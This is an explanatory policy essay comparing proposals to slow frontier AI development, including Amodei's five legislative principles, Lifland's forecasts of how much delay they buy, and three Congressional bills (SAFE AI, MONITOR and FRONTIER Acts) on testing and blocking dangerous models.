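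Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the statement in which OpenAI backed the letter as a company. OpenAI believed that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies do not think one company can solve the problem by restraining itself. It is weaker evidence of what they would accept, because it names no limit that any company would have to obey.

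In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models and warning that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the incentives but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead, which is a reason to have somebody else set the limits, but the danger is still real.

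That week, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other campaign groups made the same demand in a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

By the end of November Amodei was proposing something close to that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

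1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, applies before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones.
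5. The government can hold back models that reach certain levels of capability if safety has not kept up.

The government could block internal use and training as well as public release. This would cover what a developer does with a model in private, which cloud providers might not notice. Amodei wanted these decisions to follow a defined process so that they would not be arbitrary or secret, which is understandable given that the Pentagon had blacklisted his company. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

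The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR doesn't sell Anthropic compute or compete with it, so it is a more suitable judge than Google would be.

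Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians from wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
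| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He thinks Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's research continues in the meantime. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "very substantial". Six weeks is a long time for a company to wait for its next product, but delaying one training run may do little to slow the field.

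Lifland wants to go much further, by pausing AI research and then seeking an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replies that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so America could not gain enough time by slowing down alone. He still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work.

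### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Rules on release | Limits on the pace of development |
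|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into building them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | None directly |

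None of them, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, calls for a cloud provider to judge its customers. Providers could still be useful under the SAFE AI Act, because if the regulator limited the compute a developer could use for research, the developer's cloud billing records would help show whether it had complied. A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the government track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*.

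A law has two large advantages over pressure from suppliers. It applies to developers that own their data centres, and it can hold back every American developer at once, so a cautious developer loses less by waiting. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

But a government could also use these powers to punish a developer it dislikes. In February the Pentagon had to stretch supply-chain laws to punish Anthropic, and a court stopped part of the attempt. An administration with the power to refuse approval for any new model could delay one because its developer had turned down a military contract, and cite safety as the reason, without stretching any law. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal would make this harder, as would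 leaving the tests to people it cannot easily dismiss. The MONITOR Act's independent testers may be harder to dismiss than the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, but they might depend on fees from the companies they test.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law, or in July 2028 if it passed into law in January 2027. Amodei's waiting period, by comparison, is 60 to 90 days. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.
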